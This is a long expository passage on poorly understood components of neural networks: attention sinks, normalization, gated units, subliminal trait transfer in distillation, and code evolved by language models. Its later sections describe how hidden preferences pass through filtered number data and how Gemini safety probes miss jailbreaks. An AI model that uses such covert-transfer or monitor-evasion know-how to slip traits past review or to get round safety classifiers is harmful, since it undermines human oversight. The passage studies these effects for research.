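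Subramanian and colleagues also tried to improve OLMo-1B by retraining only its most important weights. Retraining the 100 weights they selected reduced its accuracy on a science quiz from 60.65 to 25.30 per cent, which is chance level. Retraining 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised it to 64.18 per cent. The researchers attributed the drop to changing critical weights while everything that depended on them stayed fixed. That is plausible, but Yu's list has only two super weights for this model, so at least 98 of the 100 were not on it. The random comparison was also run only once.

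Whole blocks can be critical too. Some models split each layer into many *experts* and use only a few for any token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing just a few particular experts makes the output significantly worse, especially in mathematical reasoning.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a 2026 analysis, connects the large activations to attention in four steps:

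1. In an early layer, certain tokens trigger an extreme output. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that one number in the layer's input, at a fixed position for each model, controls whether this happens.
2. Later layers only add to a token's list, so the extreme values stay there.
3. Before each attention step, the model rescales the list (normalization). The extreme values dominate the result, so tokens that carry them all end up looking nearly the same.
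4. A head can therefore learn to give a high score to that one pattern, whatever the token originally was.

### What the sinks cost

Sinks and massive activations cause little trouble in ordinary use, but they make models harder to compress. Engineers often save memory by rounding activations to a small set of evenly spaced levels. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest activations average about 2,557 and −1,507. If the levels cover that range in 127 steps, each step is 32 wide. About 99 per cent of the activations are smaller than 1.1 in magnitude, so nearly all of them round to the same level and lose their information. Yu and colleagues avoid this by removing the largest activation before rounding and putting it back afterwards.

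The numbers can also overflow. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), activations in Google's Gemma-3 exceeded the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold, about 65,500. The computer then stored them as infinity, which disrupted use of the model and further training. The horizontal bias on Ariane 5 overflowed in a similar way, although that value had no use in flight.

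### Designing the sink away

A trained model may need its massive activations even though a different model could do the same job without them. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2, with an extra learned slot in every head that could receive attention without belonging to any token. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations. Similarly, modern yeast needs the third protein in the ring of its pump, but the reconstructed ancestral ring described earlier worked with two.

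Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested the softmax account at a larger scale by adding a *gate* to each head:

```
new output = old output × gate
```

The model computes the gate, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token and multiplies the head's output by it. A head that finds nothing useful can now have a gate close to 0. Its attention shares still add up to 100 per cent, but a gate of 0.001 reduces an output of 10 to 0.01, so the head no longer has to attend to a harmless token.

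They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different gates:

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Largest activation (average over layers) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate on each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Same gate values for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the values, before the averaging | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
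| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The last row is the best evidence for the softmax account. That gate has the same position and input as the successful one, but it can't close, and the sink stayed almost unchanged. A gate that is the same for every input can't close just for the inputs where a head has nothing to add, and it also left most of the sink in place.

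Removing the sink doesn't account for all of the improvement in perplexity. The model with the gate that couldn't close still had the sink, yet it showed nearly half of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the extra flexibility that any such gate gives the model's calculations.

The gates increase running time by less than 2 per cent. A smaller gated model scored about the same as an ungated one (79.77 against 79.50) on a long-text benchmark with texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the length used in the last stage of training. This suggests the sink did little harm at those lengths. When the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens without retraining them, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ungated one 31.65. They suspect that sinks adapt badly to the change but don't have a rigorous explanation.

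### What the 2026 studies support and dispute

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports the basic argument about softmax with a mathematical proof. It considers a task in which a head should act only when a trigger appears. A one-layer softmax model can get its error close to zero only by putting nearly all its attention on a fixed token, the sink, whenever there is no trigger. A model whose attention weights don't have to sum to one needs no sink. For deeper models, the paper proves only that at least one layer must form a sink at some point where there is no trigger.

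Experiments with other formulas mostly agree. One variant adds 1 to the softmax denominator. If four tokens each score −8, they then receive only about 0.1 per cent of the attention in total, and the rest goes to no token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that this change reduced attention on the first token from 65 to 3.3 per cent. It worked less well in Xiao and colleagues' 160-million-parameter model, which still relied on several initial tokens. According to *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss similarly gives each head a learned score for an empty slot.

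*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) adds that gates interfere with sinks as they form. Gates weaken the training signal that passes through the tokens receiving the most attention, and attention doesn't build up on the first token as it does in an ungated model.

The role of massive activations is less settled. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that they lead to the sinks. But Qiu's gate on the values shrank the massive activations by almost 90 per cent, while the first token still received 29.7 per cent of the attention. In another experiment, described in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), weakening the training signal to the values suppressed massive activations, and again the sinks remained. Massive activations may therefore be one common way to mark a sink, and networks may use others when training makes that one difficult. *Transient Reserves,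 Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that the causal link depends on the model's architecture. Massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

Researchers also disagree about whether a sink is harmless. Sun and colleagues found that sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B add nearly the same list of numbers to every other token, and later layers may depend on this constant. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* cites work that distinguishes sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast information to the other tokens. A gate would be a good replacement for the first kind, but a model that lost the second kind would need another way to spread the information.

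The gating results may also not apply to the largest current models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that Qiu's evidence covers only models of up to 15 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and that newer systems use different designs and process much longer texts.

### Whole layers that can go

A model that breaks when it loses one weight may keep working without entire layers, each of which contains millions of weights. This is possible because a layer adds its output to the token's list and passes the sum on. If a layer makes only small changes, removing it leaves the next layer with almost the same list. Some layers are harder to remove. Dropping the layer of LLaMA2-7B that contains the super weight, for example, would also remove the super weight.

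*Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) removed layers from language models, then trained what was left to turn a passage into a list of numbers that a search engine can compare with other lists. Removing 30 to 50 per cent of a model reduced performance only a little. Performance fell sharply once the remaining model was down to close to a billion parameters, regardless of the share of layers removed.

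Producing text is a harder test. *PIP* (2025) removed layers from OPT-1.3B, a small language model. Its percentages correspond to 3, 5 and 7 of the model's 24 layers:

| Layers removed | Perplexity | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.9 | 29.6 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 38.7 | 26.0 |
| 7 | 98.9 | 24.5 |

Removing the first three layers did little damage, but removing four more did much more, and even then the model needed only 17 per cent less time per token. Larger models were damaged less. With about 31 per cent of its layers removed, OPT-6.7B's perplexity rose from 13.2 to 35.3. The text encoders may have done better partly because their task was easier and partly because training after the removal let the remaining layers adjust.

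*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) found that *pruned* language models, which have had some of their parameters removed, tend to repeat the same words or phrases endlessly. Retraining restored some of their knowledge, but the repetition remained a problem. A quiz with one-word answers would measure the recovered knowledge but miss the repetition. The repetition often begins at a few identifiable tokens, and replacing those tokens frequently prevented it.

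### When ablation gives the wrong answer

Removing a part can show no effect because another part takes over. Softmax causes this automatically in an attention head, by redistributing a removed token's share of attention among the remaining tokens in proportion to their existing shares. Suppose a head gives 45 per cent of its attention to each of two tokens with value 10, and 10 per cent to a third token with value 0. The output is 9. If one of the first two tokens is removed, the other gets 45/55 of the attention, or about 82 per cent, and the output is about 8.2. Each of these two tokens looks nearly redundant when removed alone, but removing both reduces the output to zero.

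Morcos and colleagues found signs of this kind of redundancy in networks trained with *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. They reasoned that a network could withstand dropout by keeping spare copies of what it had memorised, but only as many as it needed. As they predicted, networks trained on shuffled labels kept their accuracy until the share of units removed reached the share switched off in training, and then quickly got worse.

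Removing several units together can therefore change the conclusion. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that single-unit tests had made selective units look unhelpful, but a study that removed many units at once suggested that selectivity was beneficial. It adds that no ablation of a finished network can show whether the network had to develop selective units. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts. The networks didn't need selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse. Testing whether networks have to develop massive activations and sinks also required training new models, as with Sun's altered GPT-2 and Qiu's gates.

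An ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance, depending on what replaces the part. Setting massive activations to zero ruins a model's performance, while setting them to their average does no harm. Morcos and colleagues found the reverse in an image network, where replacing units with their averages did more damage than replacing them with zero. A likely reason is that those units often output zero anyway, so later layers had learned to handle it, whereas massive activations are never near zero. If the replacement value is unusual, a single ablation can't show whether the damage comes from losing information or from giving the rest of the network an input it has never received.

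Even severe damage to a model can look moderate on some tests. When Subramanian and colleagues set two super weights in OLMo-7B to zero, its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on the science quiz fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. The quiz takes whichever of four given answers the model rates most probable, so a badly damaged model can still rank the correct answer first even if it can no longer write it.

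## Design choices and traits passed from one model to the next

People choose a neural network's architecture, the operations each layer performs, but not its individual weights. They often keep an operation because networks that include it score better, whether or not anyone can explain why. One of the most popular operations, batch normalization, came with an explanation that researchers widely accepted for about three years, until it failed a direct test.

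### What batch normalization computes

Networks usually train on small groups of examples called mini-batches. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, added a step that rescales each activation by comparing it with the same unit's activations for the rest of the mini-batch:

```
normalized = (activation − batch mean) / √(batch variance + ε)
output     = γ × normalized + β
```

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero, and training adjusts γ and β along with the weights. Suppose a unit's activations for four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean and variance are both 5, so the normalized values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If γ is √5 and β is 5, the output is 2, 4, 6 and 8 again, so the network can learn to undo the normalization where it doesn't help. After training, the network uses fixed averages from the training data, so its output for one image doesn't depend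 on the others in the group.

With batch normalization, a leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the gain to steadier inputs within the network. Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which are changing too, so it has to keep readjusting. They called this problem *internal covariate shift* and argued that holding the mean and variance of a layer's inputs steady should reduce it.

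Other researchers soon built on this explanation. *Normalization Propagation* (2016), for example, proposed a method of the same name for reducing internal covariate shift without using mini-batch averages.

### Adding the instability back

Removing batch normalization from a network shows that it helps, but not why. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested its supposed benefit, stabilizing the layers' inputs, by adding random noise after each normalization. The noise's mean and spread changed at every training step, which made the inputs less stable than in an ordinary network without batch normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with undisturbed batch normalization, and much better than the ordinary network. With the same amount of noise, the ordinary network couldn't train at all.

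The mean and variance may be a poor measure of the stability described in the 2015 explanation, so Santurkar and colleagues tried a broader one based on the *gradient*, which determines how training changes a layer's weights. They compared each layer's gradient before and after an update to the earlier layers. Batch normalization often made the two differ more. In a simple 25-layer network, the two gradients were nearly the same without batch normalization. With it, they were almost unrelated, but the network still trained better.

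Santurkar and colleagues' own explanation was that batch normalization makes training more predictable. Each training step uses the gradient, the local slope of the network's error, to adjust the weights so that the error falls. If the gradient changes quickly as the weights change, only small steps are safe. The researchers found that the gradient changed much less along a step with batch normalization, by a factor of almost 100 early in training. They also proved that a single normalization layer in a network has a smoothing effect.

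Other ways of rescaling activations worked about as well, even though some made the layers' inputs shift more than in an unnormalized network. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that batch normalization's success might be "somewhat serendipitous". Smoothness may be only part of the explanation. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) gives a compatible account, which attributes the speed to separating the length of a layer's weights from their direction so that training can adjust each independently.

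The mistaken explanation did little harm to people who used the method, because they evaluated the network on its accuracy. It was more likely to mislead people looking for a replacement, because it implied that a good replacement must also control the mean and variance.

### Transformers without normalization

Most language models are *transformers*, which use a related step called layer normalization, or a simpler version called RMSNorm. These rescale a token's activations using only that token's own list, so findings about batch normalization may not apply to them. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaced every such step with a function called Dynamic Tanh:

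```
output = γ × tanh(α × activation) + β
```

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and training sets α. With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0, an activation of 0.2 becomes about 0.1, one of 4 becomes about 0.96, and one of 400 becomes almost exactly 1. Small activations therefore stay nearly proportional to one another, while extreme ones shrink much more. The function treats each activation separately, without calculating a mean or variance.

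*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that Dynamic Tanh performs about as well as normalization, and that a similar S-shaped function, Derf, outperforms both on images, speech and DNA. A network trained with either function can work without normalization, which had long seemed indispensable, though a network trained with normalization presumably still needs it. Attention sinks also proved unnecessary in models built with suitable gates.

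Dynamic Tanh may still do some of what normalization does. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives it from RMSNorm by removing the link between each activation and the others in the list. The useful part of normalization may therefore be that it limits extreme values, though the derivation doesn't prove this. Easier training doesn't explain everything either, since the Derf paper attributes most of Derf's advantage to better results on new data.

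### Gated units and "divine benevolence"

Noam Shazeer, an engineer at Google, introduced another popular operation without claiming to know why it worked. Each transformer layer has a part that multiplies a token's list by a table of weights W, applies a simple function f, and multiplies the result by a second table W₂. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) adds a third table, V:

```
ordinary:  f(xW) W₂
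gated:     (f(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂
```

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying two lists number by number. Suppose f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If xW is (2, −3) and xV is (5, 4), then f(xW) is (2, 0) and f(xW) ⊗ xV is (10, 0), so f(xW) controls how much of xV passes through. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement and credited it to "divine benevolence".

An independent comparison, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), confirmed that the gate helped. The models in this table all had 223 million parameters, and a lower final loss means better predictions:

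| Function f | Loss without a gate | Loss with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.865 | 1.832 |
| GELU | 1.863 | 1.807 |
| Swish | 1.865 | 1.806 |

Changing the activation function alone made almost no difference, so the gain came from the gate. The gate didn't improve every task. On a question-answering test, the gated ReLU model scored 21.96, down from 24.60 without the gate. The gated version with Swish, called SwiGLU, later became the usual choice in open language models.

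Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, supply part of the missing explanation. A network learns some patterns in its training data faster than others, and the *condition number*, κ, is roughly the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates. In the simplified setting they studied, the error after t steps is at most

```
(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × starting error
```

Guaranteeing a 99 per cent reduction takes about 460 steps if κ is 100, but 44 if κ is 10. Lyu and colleagues showed that a gate lowers κ in very wide two-layer networks with random inputs. In experiments that included GPT-2, gated and ungated models with the same training error had similar gaps between training and test results. They concluded that gates mainly speed up training.

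Their proof doesn't cover full-size transformers, and the 2021 results fit it only loosely. A model that merely learns faster should eventually lose its lead, but SwiGLU's lead over the standard model shrank only from 0.077 early in training to 0.059 at the end. Longer training might have closed the gap.

### Was machine learning alchemy?

In December 2017, the machine-learning conference NIPS gave Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht an award for a ten-year-old paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he was complaining that the field relied increasingly on tricks that worked well but that researchers barely understood. Santurkar and colleagues cited the speech when they said that batch normalization, too, worked well but was poorly understood.

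Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the charge was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agreed that understanding is valuable, but said that inventing new methods is also a goal, and that in the history of technology useful inventions have almost always come before the theory. He compared using only methods with a good theory to searching for lost car keys under a streetlight.

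Batch normalization supports both men's views. If engineers had waited for a correct explanation, they would have gone without faster training for years. But the noise experiment needed no new theory, so someone could have run it in 2015, before the field accepted an explanation with so little evidence.

Rahimi was less worried about photo-sharing services than about systems with more serious consequences. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he and several colleagues later proposed that researchers delete the parts of a new algorithm one at a time and check whether it still works. Such ablations can reveal parts that contribute nothing, but they wouldn't have exposed the mistake about batch normalization, because removing it slows training whichever explanation is right.

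### Inputs that nobody has reviewed

Companies that use machine learning can lose track of their models' inputs as well as their design. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). An input, or *feature*, might be a customer's age or a product's number. They identified several ways in which a model acquires features it hardly needs:

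- A *legacy feature* was useful early on, but newer features have since made it redundant and nobody has noticed.
- *Bundled features* enter together because the group improved the model and a deadline left no time to test each one.
- An *epsilon feature* raises accuracy by a tiny amount that doesn't justify the extra complexity.

A model can also rely on one of two closely related features when only the other has a lasting connection to the outcome.

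Sculley and colleagues imagined a shop that introduces new product numbers and keeps the old ones as a second input to its model during the changeover. New products have only a new number, but the model still uses the old numbers for some older products. A year later, another team deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model's predictions get worse. Searching for other code that calls the deleted code might not reveal this dependence, because the model reads the numbers as data.

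Small risks accumulate when a model has many epsilon features, each of which adds very little accuracy. Suppose a model has 40 of them, each adding 0.01 percentage points of accuracy and each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance per year of failing because its source changes. If the gains are additive, the features add 0.4 points in total, but the chance that at least one fails within a year is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 per cent.

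Sculley and colleagues recommended regularly retraining the model without each feature in turn. Like other one-at-a-time ablations, this test can make two duplicate features, such as a product's old and new numbers, both look unnecessary.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Developers often train a *student* model to imitate the outputs of a *teacher* model, which is called *distillation*. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that the student can also acquire a preference that those outputs never mention, so even a complete list of the student's inputs won't reveal everything it learns from the teacher.

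van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They gave the teacher a *system prompt*, a standing instruction, to love a particular animal and think about it all the time.
2. The teacher continued 30,000 lists of random numbers.
3. A filter rejected anything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the remaining answers.
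4. A fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, trained on those answers.
5. The researchers asked this student to name its favourite animal.

As a control, they trained another student on numbers from a model with no such instruction. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, students named several of the animals more often than the control did. The effect was larger for politicians. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, compared with about 78 per cent for the student whose teacher was told to love him.

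The group trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers of a teacher that favored pandas from the control's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Cloud's group had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers among its answers sharply reduced the effect, so the signal seemed to depend on how the numbers were arranged.

### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud's group reported that the preference passed between copies of the same model but not between models that started from different weights. They also gave a mathematical reason, which a toy model with two weights can illustrate. The student's weights are (1, 1), and the teacher is a copy whose weights have changed to (4, 2). Each model answers a question by multiplying each weight by an input and adding the results.

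Suppose a student model has weights (1, 1), its teacher has weights (4, 2), and each answers a question by multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results. For a question about numbers with inputs (1, 2), the student answers 3 and the teacher 8. One training step changes each of the student's weights by 0.1 × the difference between the answers × that weight's input, which gives the student weights of (1.5, 2). For a question about owls with inputs (2, 0), the student's answer has now risen from 2 to 3, towards the teacher's 8, although the student trained only on numbers.

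A small enough step of this kind never moves the student's weights farther from the teacher's, whatever the question. But it doesn't necessarily bring the student closer to the teacher on every trait. For a question with inputs (1, −1), the student's answer moves from 0 to −0.5, away from the teacher's 2. Something similar may explain why van der Weijden's Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. If a larger student network started from different weights than its teacher, the same weight might do a different job in each, and imitating the teacher's numbers would not necessarily bring the student's other answers closer to the teacher's.

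Small image classifiers show the importance of shared starting weights most clearly. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a student that imitated only some extra outputs unrelated to the task reached 75 per cent accuracy when it shared the teacher's starting weights, compared with under 10 per cent when it didn't. The size of the effect varies a lot. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports accuracies ranging from 26 to 76 per cent between runs of a similar experiment with handwritten digits.

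Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. They trained many students on filtered numbers under different settings and counted those whose preference exceeded that of every control student:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
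| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains between different models were usually small, although one student with different starting weights and data order gained 61 points. In Pythia, the largest of these gains often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability. Most of the detailed tests used a 160-million-parameter model, so the figures may not apply to larger ones. Tang's group had to train new models for the comparison because the published versions that were supposed to have different starting weights did not.

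Whether the teacher and student started from the same model mattered less when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than a list of numbers. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of the 30 a different model was a better teacher than the student's own model.

### What else the effect depends on

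Some models seem largely immune. Ministral showed almost no effect in van der Weijden's tests, and Gemma showed less than Qwen. The type of data also matters, as chess moves carried preferences more weakly than numbers did. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), preferences passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text despite heavy filtering, but the effect was strong for only two of five traits.

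Researchers disagree about how the training method affects the transfer of traits. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. They found that transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang's group did get transfer when training all the weights of its small Pythia model, so the title of Nief's paper is too broad, though it may be accurate for larger models under common settings.

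Nief's group also found that an inherited preference can show mainly under the system prompt used in training. They trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt. With that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. With no prompt, the figure was 12.9 per cent, close to the original model's 8.9. In another case, the student mentioned wolves 97.9 per cent of the time under the prompt used in training and 0.9 per cent under a different one. A tester who used only the different prompt would conclude that the student had not inherited the preference.

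Testing for one exact trait can miss a related one. In Nief's work, student models whose teacher favoured wolves often named the wolverine. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) covered 30 favourite colours and found that students also shifted towards colours similar to the teacher's favourite.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the effect to a single *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's activations. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and the student learns a similar shift by imitating the numbers the teacher writes. When the researchers blocked the shift in the teacher, its written numbers passed on almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

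Blank's group found the shift in the student by comparing its activations with the original model's. Developers who had kept a copy of the original could therefore look for such a shift without knowing what the student had inherited. To correct it, they would also have to choose a layer, which Blank's group did by measuring a preference they already knew the student had.

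## Programs evolved by language models

A program written by a language model is ordinary text, often with comments, so it is easier to inspect than a preference encoded in numbers. An automatic search can still fill such a program with parts that nobody has explained.

### How the search works

Google DeepMind established the method with FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025), which replace the random edits of genetic programming with edits from a language model. Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, describe a loop that such systems share:

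1. An archive stores the candidate programs and their scores.
2. The system picks one or more parents from the archive, usually favouring high scores.
3. A language model reads the parents' code and proposes an edit, or combines ideas from several parents.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it, and the program joins the archive.

One popular test problem is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator checks that no circles overlap or extend outside the square, then adds up the radii. The best programs reach about 2.636. A 500-line program gets the same score as a 50-line program that finds the same packing, so the score does not discourage extra code.

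### Growth in 121 searches

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of records from 121 searches. The searches used four systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five language models on 16 tasks. Six tasks were mathematical problems in Python, and ten were programming-contest problems in C++. Each search ran for 100 iterations.

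On the mathematical tasks, the best program at the end of the search had a median of 1.33 times as many lines and 1.70 times as many numerical constants as the *seed*, the program the search started from. On the contest problems, neither count changed much. The contest seeds were already long, and the searches mostly refined them in place.

That is modest growth, but the winning programs had been through few edits. The median winner was six edits from its seed on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems, because most of the 100 iterations went into branches that did not lead to the winner. If six edits lengthen a program by a third, each adds about 5 per cent, and 100 successive edits at that rate would make the program more than 100 times as long. Growth might well slow before then, but these searches are too short to show whether it would.

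They also do not show how much of the added code did anything. Pelleriti and colleagues built a tool, EvoReplay, that can rerun any step of a recorded search. They list ablation among its uses, but report no results from removing components one at a time, either in the paper or in its appendices. The nearest case is an edit to a program for the Heilbronn problem, in which the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The model deleted the program's final phase, and the score rose by 0.067. The edit also changed the number of restarts, the length of each run and two temperature settings. The deleted phase may have been inert or harmful, or it may have been useful and the new settings more than made up for its loss.

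### Which edits raised the score

A language model labelled every edit in EvoTrace with one or more of nine types. The most common type was changing constants, but other types were more likely to raise the score:

| Type of edit | Number of edits | Odds ratio for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing an outside library | 104 | 3.58 |
| Doing the same calculation faster | 464 | 1.61 |
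| Replacing a core part of the algorithm | 1,075 | 1.55 |

If one in five of the other edits raised the score (odds of 1 to 4), an odds ratio of 3.58 would mean that about 47 per cent of library edits raised it (odds of 3.58 to 4).

The library figure is also the least reliable. One of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels agreed well except on the library label. About two-thirds of all edits also had more than one label. In one search, the model imported two libraries for numerical optimization and rewrote the whole method around them, so the higher score can't be attributed to the import alone.

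Edits that changed constants were 27 per cent more common in the lineages of the final winners than among edits in general, so they weren't wasted effort.

### Deleted lines that come back

Pelleriti and colleagues noticed in the records that the models kept restoring code they had deleted earlier. The researchers checked every added line against the lines already deleted in the same lineage. In the median search, about 30 per cent of the added lines had been deleted before, and they typically returned after five iterations.

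In one search on the Heilbronn problem, a line in the program set a cooling rate to 0.99992. The model changed the value to 0.99988, restored the original within four iterations, removed it again four iterations later, and restored it again five iterations after that. A programmer who finds 0.99992 in the final program might assume it was chosen for a reason.

The share of exact copies is probably lower than 30 per cent. The main text calls the returning lines byte-identical, but an appendix says the figure also covers lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. Pelleriti and colleagues also found that the rate rose during 118 of the 121 searches, which they interpret as budget spent on discarded material. Part of the rise may be automatic, because as a search runs, there are more deleted lines for a new line to match.

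How the model changes the program also seems to matter. On one contest problem, lines that returned with only their numbers changed made up 20 per cent of the code changes when DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote edits to the existing program, but 2 per cent when it wrote out the whole program each time.

### Tuning an earlier program instead

If much of the search consists of changing constants, a cheaper method might do the same job. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of searches and left their structure alone. A language model picked out up to eight constants in each program and suggested a range for each. *Bayesian optimization*, which uses the results so far to choose the next values to try, then had 24 attempts to find better settings. They defined

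```
tuning gap = best score of the whole search − best score from tuning one program
```

A large positive gap would mean that the search had found a better structure, and a gap of zero or less would mean that new constants were enough.

Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs tested. It matched or beat the final best score of the search that produced the program in 13 of the 15 cases where the two were compared. In the most extreme case, a search on the Heilbronn problem reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning one of its intermediate programs reached 0.886.

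On these tasks, then, the code that the search added after the midpoint was mostly unnecessary for reaching its final score. Deleting that code from the final program could still lower the score, just as deleting a gene harmed Aevol's complex organisms even though they would have done better with a single gene. The comparison covers only 15 programs, and Pelleriti and colleagues report it only for mathematical tasks.

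Much of the winning code is also accidental. For each of 36 programs that had set a new record in their search, researchers sent the original prompt to a language model ten more times. The replies almost never reproduced the record-setting program, but the median reply achieved 76 per cent of the record score with different code. The winning code is one way to get most of that score, and another reply would have left a maintainer with different code to explain.

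### Better scores on the wrong test

The contest problems have public tests, which the searches used as their evaluator, and private tests, which they did not use. Pelleriti and colleagues scored 30 searches on the private tests. In nine of them, the final program did worse than the seed even though its public score had risen. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. Some of the code that raised the public scores must have been useless or harmful on other inputs, like the second branch of the squaring program that failed from 4 upwards.

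In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show in more detail how complicated parts enter a program late in a search. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, and theirs uses those of Google's Gemini to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave AlphaEvolve a simple attention-based probe and let it generate and score about 2,500 designs. They then examined two of the best, one from fairly early in the search and one from the very end.

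The early program's change to the starting probe is easy to understand. The probe averages scores over the tokens of a request, so a short harmful passage in a long request may barely raise the average. If one token scores 10 and 999 others score 0, the average is 0.01 but the maximum is 10. The early program takes the maximum for each of several scorers and combines the results. The late program does something similar but adds what Kramár and colleagues call "complicated gating and regularization".

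| Probe | Test error | Attacks missed in very long requests | Known jailbreaks missed | Median score on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe (starting design) | 3.53% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 0.9834 |
| Early program | 2.87% | 7.79% | 42.28% | 0.9830 |
| Late program | 2.53% | 4.76% | 11.28% | 0.9833 |

Test error is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. *Jailbreaks* are attacks reworded to get past a model's defences. The last column gives a different model's scores on other classification problems, such as sorting news articles. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

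Both evolved programs improved less on the test data than expected from their scores during the search. Kramár and colleagues think luck explains part of the difference. A probe's accuracy depends on its random starting weights, so a search that keeps the best scorers also keeps designs that happened to start with good weights. The researchers reduced this problem by training each design several times before scoring it.

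The late program's extra parts may still be useful. It had a lower test error than the early one and missed far fewer jailbreaks, although the search had not optimized for jailbreaks. On the other tasks, all three designs were practically equal, so any benefit seems specific to the original problem. We can't tell from the table which added parts produced the improvement, because the two programs differ in several ways at once. For further experiments, the researchers chose a probe they had designed themselves. Its test error was 2.64 per cent, and the difference from the late program could easily be due to chance.

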